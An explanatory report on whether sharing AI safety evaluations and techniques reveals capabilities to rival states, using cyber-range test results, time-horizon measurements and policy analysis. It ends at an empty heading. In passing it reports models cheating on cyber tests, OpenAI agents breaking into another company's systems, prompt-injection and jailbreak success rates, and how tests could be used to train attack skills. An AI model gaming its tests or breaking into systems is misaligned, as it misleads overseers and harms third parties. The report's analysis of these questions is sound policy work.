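# Can sharing AI safety information reveal a state's capabilities to its rivals?

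## What is shared about AI safety, and what could a rival gain from it?

AI safety information is what governments, companies and researchers have learned about the harm that advanced AI systems could do and how to prevent it. Much of it is already shared. Companies publish test reports, allied governments test systems together, and American and Chinese officials have met to talk about AI. States have good reason to want this exchange, because an accident with an AI system, or an attack that uses one, could affect other countries. But AI also matters to military and economic power, and a state that explains how it tests and controls its systems may reveal a lot about the systems themselves.

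In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government laboratory, published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a new AI system from the American company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

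A rival state's analyst could gain two kinds of information from that page. The first is the size of the capability gap, meaning how far one state's best AI systems are ahead of another's, in performance or in months. If the best model in the analyst's own country gets stuck on a similar test at the point where the older Claude did, the analyst can roughly estimate the gap. The second is know-how that helps narrow the gap. The institute described the kind of network it had built and said it allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. It also reported that performance was still improving at that limit, which suggests to an engineer that a model they already have may become a better attacker if it runs for longer.

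A table of scores alone shows the gap between two states' systems but teaches a rival almost nothing, while a training method can teach a rival a great deal without showing how good its inventor's systems are. Scores can also go out of date sooner than technical lessons. The April scores for Mythos Preview were out of date within weeks, though the lesson about computing time still held. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network that the April version had failed to solve.

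A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the field is moving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time of AI cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. A state whose best model was half as capable as the leader's would have been eight months behind on the first estimate and less than five on the second, even if neither model had changed.

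### Results, findings and techniques

The test on The Last Ones was a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. A low score means little if nobody tried hard to get a high one, so testers put much of their effort into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to get a system's best performance. Elicitation can be very simple. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding the instruction to "think step by step" markedly improved language models' performance on many tasks. A score therefore mostly gives a rival knowledge of the gap, while an account of how the testers got it gives the rival know-how.

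Developers run such evaluations on their own systems, and AI safety institutes run them too. In this report, an AI safety institute is any government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 had a third name built around "Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institutes depend on companies for access to their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements under which Google, Microsoft and xAI let the American institute test models before and after release, alongside older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

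A state can publish findings about AI systems built in another state. Britain's institute has several times the budget of its American counterpart, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American one. So a good part of what is publicly known about the limits of American AI comes from the British institute.

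A finding of dangerous capability goes beyond a score because it is a conclusion that a particular system can do a particular harmful thing, with more or less detail about how. The AI Security Institute concluded from its April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It declined to conclude the same about well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Companies also discover dangerous uses after release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

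Sharing findings can reveal secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of estimating what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's infrastructure. Doing this well requires detailed knowledge of the infrastructure, which a joint project would reveal to the partner. Such knowledge is collateral information, meaning whatever an exchange or inspection reveals beyond its intended content. How much of it leaks depends on filterability, which is how well the disclosing side can separate the fact it wants to share from other information and check that it has done so.

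The third kind of material is the safety technique, a method meant to make an AI system more reliable, controllable or understandable. The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. It made models more useful as well as better behaved, so Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a case of a capability externality, a gain in general performance that is a side effect of safety work. Anyone who receives the technique also receives the gain. Company and university researchers develop many of these methods, and they collaborate across borders. By the count Bucknall and colleagues use, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers.

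A published paper rarely contains everything needed to repeat the work. Some of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down but pass on by working together. The form of an exchange therefore matters as well as its subject, because a visitor may learn things during a month of joint testing that the final report leaves out.

### Who receives it

Safety information may go to the public, to allied governments or to a rival government. Publication reaches all three, so a government that decides to publish is also deciding to inform its rivals.

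Allies can share more under agreements with each other. The American and British institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing, and in 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Bucknall and colleagues call this collaboration, meaning joint activity towards a shared goal, and distinguish it from coordination, in which states endorse common aims and pursue them separately. Their example of coordination is the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union signed at Seoul, and coordination of this kind requires states to reveal hardly anything.

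The American and Chinese governments have had little direct exchange by comparison. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a later summit in Beijing, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* endorsed a proposal by Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, to set up official channels on AI risks and share limited information about misuse and safety incidents. That would be a modest start, and it would not include test results or methods.

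Governments can also change who sees the same material. The American institute published assessments of AI models until mid-2026. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said that officials told the institute in June to stop publishing them while the government carried out a new executive order. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Journal story mentions national-security concerns in general but does not report that anyone stopped publication because of what a foreign government might infer.

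### Why rivals might want to inform each other

Secrecy also has drawbacks, and the classic account of them comes from institutionalists, who hold that international institutions can make cooperation possible even among self-interested states. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane asks why governments fail to conclude agreements that would leave all of them better off. He borrows his answer from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. In an invented example, half the cars on offer are worth $10,000, the other half are "lemons" worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A cautious buyer offers the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise that mostly lemons remain, and offers fall towards $4,000, so sales that both sides wanted never take place.

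Keohane argues that governments discount each other's promises in much the same way. A government thinking of joining an agreement needs to know its partner's resources and intentions, and whether the partner will keep its word when doing so becomes inconvenient. The partner knows far more about these things and has reasons to misrepresent them. International regimes, the rules and procedures that states agree on in a given field, help by setting standards that members can use to judge one another's conduct. They may also include a secretariat that gives every member the same unbiased information. Keohane considers these informational functions the most important ones that regimes perform.

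Suppose one state says that it tests every powerful AI model before release, or that its best model cannot yet carry out a cyberattack alone. Its rival has no particular reason to believe either statement. Credible test results would give the rival a reason to believe it, and therefore a reason to hold back in return.

Keohane writes that American officials often lamented that their government leaked "like a sieve" and so put itself at a disadvantage with its rivals. He accepts that openness has disadvantages but argues that secrecy does too, because foreigners cannot tell how serious a closed government's commitments are and so give them less weight. He cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who asked in 1960 how the United States could prove that it was not planning a surprise attack if the Soviet Union suspected one. Schelling thought that telling the truth would not be enough and that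 there had to be some way of authenticating the facts. But Keohane's main examples come from trade, money and oil, and a trading partner that learns more about a country does not usually become more dangerous to it, whereas a military rival might. Openness sufficient to reassure a rival may also give it a military advantage, a problem that scholars of arms control call the transparency–security trade-off.

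### The worry from in front and from behind

Keohane himself observes that when states pool research and development information, weak states can gain much but have little to contribute, which is the first step in the leading state's case. Weak states are more eager to join than strong ones and less willing to pay for their own research, but the arrangement fails without the strong states.

A security official in Washington could argue that the American lead in AI is an asset the country has paid for, and that sharing safety information puts it at risk. The order of June 2026 makes protecting that lead official policy. It includes guarding technological advantages from foreign adversaries, according to the summary in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The lead may also be short, which would make each leak more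 serious. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same things eventually, but that even a few months could be an important advantage if progress at the top laboratories speeds up. On this view, sharing only what makes AI safer would not eliminate the risk. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which let a driver go faster and more dangerously. An army that could not trust its AI would hesitate to use it, and a safety technique learned from a rival might remove that hesitation.

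This official sees sharing results as no safer than sharing methods, and neither can be taken back once a rival has read it. A government that learns before anyone else what a new model can do to a computer network gains a head start in attack and defence, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* says a state would want to keep this private anyway. Published scores would also show a rival where it trails, and so where to direct its spending and espionage.

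This is the strongest form of the worry, but few people who hold it want to end all contact. A state can lead in one part of the field and trail in another, so it may still have something to learn from a rival. According to RAND's commentary, the United States should continue talks with China on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where it might learn something because all three of China's AI regulations already require some form of incident reporting.

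Writers who take the leader's side tend to focus on know-how. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating on AI safety: advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere, advancing a rival's in particular, exposing sensitive information about other strategic technologies, and giving a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They do not claim that the list is complete, and it does not include the risk that a rival learns how far ahead or behind it is.

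For a lagging state, the main danger may be that rivals learn how far behind it is. This worry has to be partly inferred, since a government that fears looking weak has little reason to say so. Rivals who are unsure may overestimate its capabilities and treat it more cautiously, and a shared test result would end that uncertainty. The result might also show the leader how long it has before the lagging state catches up, and whether its restrictions on advanced chip sales are working. Sharing a list of security flaws would be even worse, because the leader could exploit them.

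American practice gives such a government some grounds for suspicion. Senator Budd's office, arguing that CAISI should keep publishing, praised it for "highlighting, in a public fashion, the relative capability of leading Chinese AI models" compared with American ones, and for exposing security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid them. CAISI could do this without China's help because DeepSeek's models are openly available. This is unilateral monitoring, in which a country watches a rival by its own means, such as satellites and spies. Cooperative monitoring, with the rival's consent and help, would reach systems the rival has not released, and a Chinese official would have to consider whether those results would also end up in an American report on how far China is behind. The Soviet Union had a similar suspicion in the 1950s about Open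 Skies, an American proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air.

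## What can a rival infer about capabilities from evaluation results?

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is a much harder test than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began with a network connection but no login. They had to recover a scrambled copy of the administrator's password for the fictional company's research systems. AISI had planted routes for the attacker in its earlier networks but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own way in.

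A rival's engineers could not have learned this by buying access to the models, because AISI tested them without the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks. The year's other big disclosures were similar. Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available when AISI tested it in April, and OpenAI's customers could not yet use Astra when the company announced how dangerous it was. For everyday abilities such as writing software, a published score adds little because a rival can try the product.

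### From a score to a gap in months

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one run to an unrelated fault. Those scores don't show which model is better, but the time and cost per run do. By Help Net Security's figures, the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was almost three times as fast at about 40% of the cost. A rival also learns that the running cost would hardly deter an attacker who had such a model.

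To measure the gap, the rival also needs a score for one of its own country's models on the same scale, which testers often provide. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Since the leading closed models are mostly American, a British laboratory had in effect published an estimate of the American lead over China, and shown that it was shrinking, without any agreement between the two governments. But the estimate compares release dates, so it leaves out the models a worried government would most want to know about, those that companies in either country have built but not yet released.

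A series of dated scores also shows how fast the field is moving. The best-known series is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by timing people at work. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

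If horizons double every seven months, a model whose horizon is four times as long as another's is two doublings, or 14 months, ahead. That estimate is only as reliable as the trend it assumes. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster of AISI's two estimates for cyber capabilities, and that it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump. A rival could see in the spring that the leaders had pulled ahead, but not whether they would continue at that pace.

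Failures can show where a model's bottlenecks are. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish the AI Security Institute's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. That detail was useful to a rival only until the May version finished Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts by Shah's account.

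Testers' descriptions of how they elicited a model's capabilities help a rival judge how close a score is to the model's limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit, so its April score was a minimum. A week after Anthropic announced the model, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, passed on an argument by Drew Breunig. If the model keeps finding flaws as long as somebody pays to run it, defenders must spend more on finding them than attackers spend on exploiting them. A government short of advanced chips could conclude from the same evidence that the shortage would limit how well it could use a strong model, as well as whether it could train one.

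### What a crossed threshold adds

Some developers announce when a model crosses a danger threshold they defined in advance. In OpenAI's scheme, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level, the first model it had placed there.

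OpenAI backed this up with an account of its tests, in which Astra escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control. A customer would be unlikely to see these capabilities. The published benchmark results came from a version with special access for security work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that few people would get the strongest features.

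A threshold is cruder than a score because it doesn't show how far above the line a model is, but rivals could learn a good deal more from OpenAI's dates. The August notice mentioned tests from "the past few days", so rivals learned about Astra almost as soon as the company did, and at least 25 days before the public could use it. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and a measurement takes it at least a week or two, so its dates reveal much less about models in development. OpenAI had also released its first model at the next level down, High, in February. A rival could therefore estimate that the step from High to Critical took about seven months.

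OpenAI revealed something about its next models when it explained its precautions. It said it had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra and had restarted a large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also referred to "rapid progress in our internal research". A competitor could conclude that a successor was coming, probably some weeks late, and that the delay was due to the security of the training systems, with no sign of a shortage of chips or ideas. People did not need this information to understand what Astra could do to a computer network, although it did help them judge how OpenAI was handling the risk.

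How much should a rival's opinion change after an announcement like this? Take some illustrative numbers. The rival thinks a small gap and a large gap equally likely. It also thinks that the leader would announce a crossed threshold with probability 0.8 if the gap were large and 0.2 if it were small. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how strongly it predicted the news, so after the announcement the probability of a large gap is

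(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and the rival's belief has risen from 50% to 80%. Now suppose that the leader's companies also make announcements as a precaution, whenever they cannot exclude the danger. They still announce with probability 0.8 if the gap is large, but the 0.2 becomes 0.6. The same sum gives 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%. The announcement may sound just as alarming, yet the rival has learned very little about the gap.

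OpenAI's August notice about Astra was precautionary, and a firm finding followed 25 days later. To continue the example, suppose the company confirms three-quarters of its notices when the gap is large and a quarter when it is small. A confirmation then raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the gap is large from 57% back to 80%. So a developer that warns early and confirms later reveals the same information in the end. Companies could hide more by issuing only precautionary notices without following up, but this would leave allies and the public as unsure as the rival.

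### Learning that something is possible

Sometimes a rival learns that something can be done without learning how, which is called an existence proof. One example came in 2026, the day after the Zero Energy results. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, wanted an immediate move to newer encryption. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, says that leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Officials did not say which companies, what they had found or how serious it was. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent AI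 advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in use.

This still gave a foreign codebreaking agency good reason to think that AI systems can find new weaknesses in working encryption, and that at least one such weakness worried the NSA enough to prompt a public warning. An American official also told the Journal that the discovery was different from some theoretical work Anthropic had published that week, so a rival could rule that work out.

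Just learning that a competitor has succeeded can change what a rival decides to do. Suppose a research programme would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it worked. A director who gives it a 20% chance expects a return of $60 million and turns it down. If she hears that a competitor has succeeded, she might raise the chance to 60%, which makes the expected return $180 million and the programme worth funding. Her team will also be slower to give up. When an approach fails, they will look for their own mistake, whereas before they might have concluded that the goal was impossible.

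A result showing that a capability is possible reveals more to rivals the more surprising it is. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A foreign laboratory with the same expectation learned a lot on 1 December, while one that had extended the trend lines from the spring might have learned little more than the date. A rival that knows a result is possible may still lack the means to repeat it, since the $168 cost of a run does not include the cost of training the model.

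The encryption case also shows why a government may accept the leak. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. Each month the NSA delayed its warning would have let them collect more. The agency could hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to replace their encryption at once without also revealing to foreign governments that it had a reason.

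### How much error the results contain

All these inferences assume that published results are accurate measurements, but the results are often rough. A faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models reach internal services they were supposed to work their way towards. Help Net Security reports that the test was also easier than a real attack because no human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it was able to show. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the result overstates or understates what the models would do to a real company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results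 do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Errors in a test matter less to a rival that wants to know the gap between models. If the test is equally too easy for every model, the error largely cancels out when the rival compares them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both Astra models succeeded every time. It would take a large error affecting only one side to produce that result without a real gap in capability.

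Tests also have too few hard tasks to rank the most capable models reliably. In May 2026, when METR added its result for an early version of Mythos Preview, it also added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had earlier expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR therefore cannot reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, and a rival would most like to know how models in that range rank.

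Time horizons also depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. If horizons double every seven months, a 30% error equals about three and a half months of progress and a 60% error more than nine. AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months. The two organisations measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an analyst who relied on time horizons could get the lead wrong by as much as the lead itself. The error would not cancel out when comparing models, because it mainly inflates the scores of those near the top of the scale, so a rival further down would tend to overestimate how far behind it was.

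In another note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It also reports that time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A rival that judged the leader's general ability by the software figures would badly overestimate it.

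Cheating by the models can also make scores misleading. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study broke the rules on cyber tasks. Cheating rates vary widely between models. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, described in Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, one OpenAI model gamed its score 0.8% of the time and one Google model 62.8%. METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes. Where testers are less careful, cheating raises some models' scores much more than others', and a rival who compares the scores will misjudge the difference in capability.

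Developers can run into a similar problem when a model has already seen the test material during training. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the material before, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The perfect score was a poor guide to Astra's level, but Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version.

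Noise in evaluation results can hide small differences in capability but does little to hide large ones. If a government publishes two scores a few points apart, its rivals can infer almost nothing reliable from the gap. They will notice if a new model always solves a test that earlier models never solved, whatever caveats come with the result.

### Would a rival believe the results?

A developer could easily mislead its rivals by making a model look weak. METR's staff choose the software that lets the model use tools and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks before a full evaluation, and they later check that the model had enough tokens to finish. A developer could do all of this badly on purpose, and an outsider who saw only the score would not know. Exaggerating a model's capabilities is harder to sustain, because independent testers may get access to the model, customers eventually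 will, and some claims can be checked sooner. For example, Astra used two previously unknown software flaws during its tests, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

A rival may doubt a high score. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating about Mythos, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then collected the public evidence on Mythos. A foreign official could also suspect AI companies of exaggerating, because they compete for customers and investors. AISI has no product to sell, and it published its own setup error, which it would have had reason to omit if it wanted to impress China. But it is part of an allied government and tests American models with the companies' cooperation, so an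 official in Beijing could still distrust its results.

An announcement about a model's capabilities is easier to believe if making it has drawbacks for the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs strong safeguards during development, even if the company never means to release it. OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. A company that only wanted attention could have found a less disruptive way to get it. But some of the delays followed an incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This makes the delays weaker evidence of Astra's capabilities, because OpenAI might have paused some of this work even if Astra had been less capable.

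A rival should give more weight to a credible high score than to a low one, because anyone can make a model fail a task such as Zero Energy, but nobody can make it solve one that is beyond its abilities. A state that hopes to reassure others with test results will therefore find it much harder to show convincingly that its AI is not dangerous than to show that it is.

### Findings about weaknesses

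Evaluators also look for ways to make a model misbehave, and these findings mainly interest state or criminal attackers. Fakti reports that Gray Swan's tests include attempts to take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The attempts worked 2.3% of the time against one Google model and 94.3% against one from Nvidia. An attacker can see from these rates which model would be the easier target, but a competitor learns little about who is ahead, because a more capable model is not necessarily harder to manipulate.

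How much an attacker gains from published results depends on how detailed they are. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can infer that some tricks still work, but not which ones. The text of the successful requests would be far more useful to an attacker, and the public would learn little more from it about how safe the model is.

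If a developer repairs a weakness before anyone publishes it, the finding loses most of its value to an attacker, whereas delaying an announcement about a model's capabilities does not make the model less capable. Some weaknesses take longer to repair than a publisher can reasonably wait. Bucknall and colleagues note that models remain open to jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get round their safeguards, despite significant advances in training them to behave. A general jailbreaking method might work on several countries' systems, including those of the state that published it.

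## Can safety techniques and test methods make a rival's AI more capable?

A rival that learns it is behind still has to work out how to catch up, and shared safety research can sometimes help. The sharing state's loss depends on how much the research improves the rival's models and how soon the rival would have found the same thing on its own.

Safety work can improve a rival's models in four ways. A safety training technique can make a model a better product. The methods testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can also improve its performance in ordinary use. Developers can train a model on a test that safety researchers wrote to detect danger. And findings about how a model works internally can suggest a more efficient design.

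### Training methods and tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the standard example of a safety technique that also improves the product. Raters prefer answers that are correct and follow the instructions as well as ones that are honest and harmless, so the same training makes the model a better assistant. RAND points out that developers can use RLHF to make a model follow Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as to make it favour freedom and equality. A state that shared a new method of this kind would therefore help its rival build a better product with whatever values the rival chose.

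Elicitation methods used in testing can easily be reused in products. According to Bucknall and colleagues, some reasoning models now have the instruction to "think step by step" in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message. A rival can copy such an instruction with no effort. This complicates sharing evaluation methods, because the elicitation methods that make a test result trustworthy are also the ones most likely to improve a rival's model.

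Developers can also use a test to train a model. RAND gives the example of an evaluation that measures how well a model can help with cyberattacks, which developers could also use to teach a model to carry them out. If a simulated network automatically records how far an attacker gets, a developer can run a model on it thousands of times, adjust the model to favour the choices it made in the most successful runs, and repeat. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies that copy a stronger model's answers will probably still need this trial-and-error training and will have to build environments for it. A government that handed over a finished test network would save them some of that work. RAND describes this as a possibility and gives no case of a state exploiting a shared test this way.

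A milder version has happened with GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators hoped it would support experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. By 2026 Epoch AI was using it as an ordinary capability test, to measure how much of the skill of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was retained by smaller models trained on its answers. Bucknall and colleagues call the general problem benchmark-chasing, in which a hard test leads developers to work on raising their scores. They add that this could be useful if the test measured safety. Developers can use a question set like GPQA to track their progress but not to learn how to improve, so it gives away less than a working training environment would.

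### From interpretability to a more efficient design

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. RAND says that findings from this research have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases, but doesn't name any. One case is H3, a design that Fu, Dao and colleagues built around two tasks from interpretability research (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022).

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with the tokens before it. Doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so the computation they need grows almost in proportion to its length. They should therefore need less computation than Transformers on long texts, but in 2022 they were worse at modelling language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

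Earlier interpretability research had argued that Transformers pick up patterns from the text in front of them mostly by finding an earlier match and copying what came after it. The H3 team tested this ability with two tasks. In one, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". In the other, it has to recall what followed a special marker earlier in the text. A small Transformer-style model scored 100% on both. An existing state space model, S4D, scored 86% on the pairs, where guessing would give 25%, and 35.6% on the marker task.

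The team concluded that state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens from different parts of a text, and designed H3 to supply both. One part keeps the most recent tokens available, and another stores information for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies these stored signals by the current input to detect matches. It scored 99.8% on the pairs task and 100% on the marker task.

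The improvement carried over to real text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), S4D had a perplexity of 24.9, H3 had 21.0 and a Transformer had 20.6. A hybrid that used H3 in most layers and attention in two had 19.6, better than the Transformer. The team then built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which could generate text 2.4 times faster than Transformers.

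An attempt to understand Transformers did help another group design a competitor to them. But the same experiments suggest that interpretability contributed less to the best result than it might seem. When Fu and colleagues added two attention layers to an older state space design, it reached 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid. Some of the speed also came from a better way of running the calculations on existing chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability. The largest H3 model was also small by later standards, since DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time. Other researchers kept working on the problem, and *Zoology* (2023), a paper about recall in efficient language models, cites both H3 and the interpretability research behind it, although a citation doesn't show how much the later work gained.

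A design that needs less computing power is most useful to developers who are short of it. RAND gives the example of Chinese companies under American chip export controls. Research that leads to such designs is also hard for a government to control. An official reviewing the original interpretability research would have seen an explanation of how existing models work, with no new design in it.

### Which kinds of cooperation look safest?

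Bucknall and colleagues apply their four risks to four areas where states could cooperate. Verification mechanisms are technical ways of checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Protocols are written standards and good practice, for instance on what counts as an AI incident. Infrastructure is shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are methods for testing models.

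| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if the parties check only claims they already know about | A real concern, since inspectors could learn about chips and security systems | A partner could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance; open development would help to expose it |
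| Protocols | Very unlikely, because they write down existing knowledge | Minimal where the parties share that knowledge | Avoidable if they stay away from sensitive topics | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though the extra contribution may be small | Possible, but partners would probably notice | Depends on whether it builds on sensitive national systems | High, through misuse of computers or hidden flaws |
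| Evaluations | Unlikely directly; benchmark-chasing may have an indirect effect | A real concern for elicitation methods and tests of dangerous capabilities | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias or false content | Low for joint question sets, higher for joint testing with access to models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise states to avoid the last two. The paper supports these expert judgements with reasoning and examples, but it doesn't measure how much anyone has leaked.

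The paper argues that shared infrastructure is unlikely to give a rival a secret advantage, because every partner can use it and could more easily detect what the others are doing on it. That makes sense for a jointly run computing centre, but it looks too optimistic for shared software, which a rival can copy and use at home, where nobody else can see.

The risk of cooperating can differ more within an area of AI safety than between areas. Bucknall and colleagues think that states could share general testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, without revealing sensitive national infrastructure. They also think that evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI models is less risky than evaluating the models themselves. A government could therefore reject joint cyberattack tests and still work with a rival on ways to catch a misbehaving model.

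The four areas don't include training techniques or interpretability, so the table is little help in deciding whether to share a new technique like RLHF or a new finding like the one that led to H3. For those decisions, a government would need evidence of how closely safety and capability are connected.

### How closely do safety and capability scores move together?

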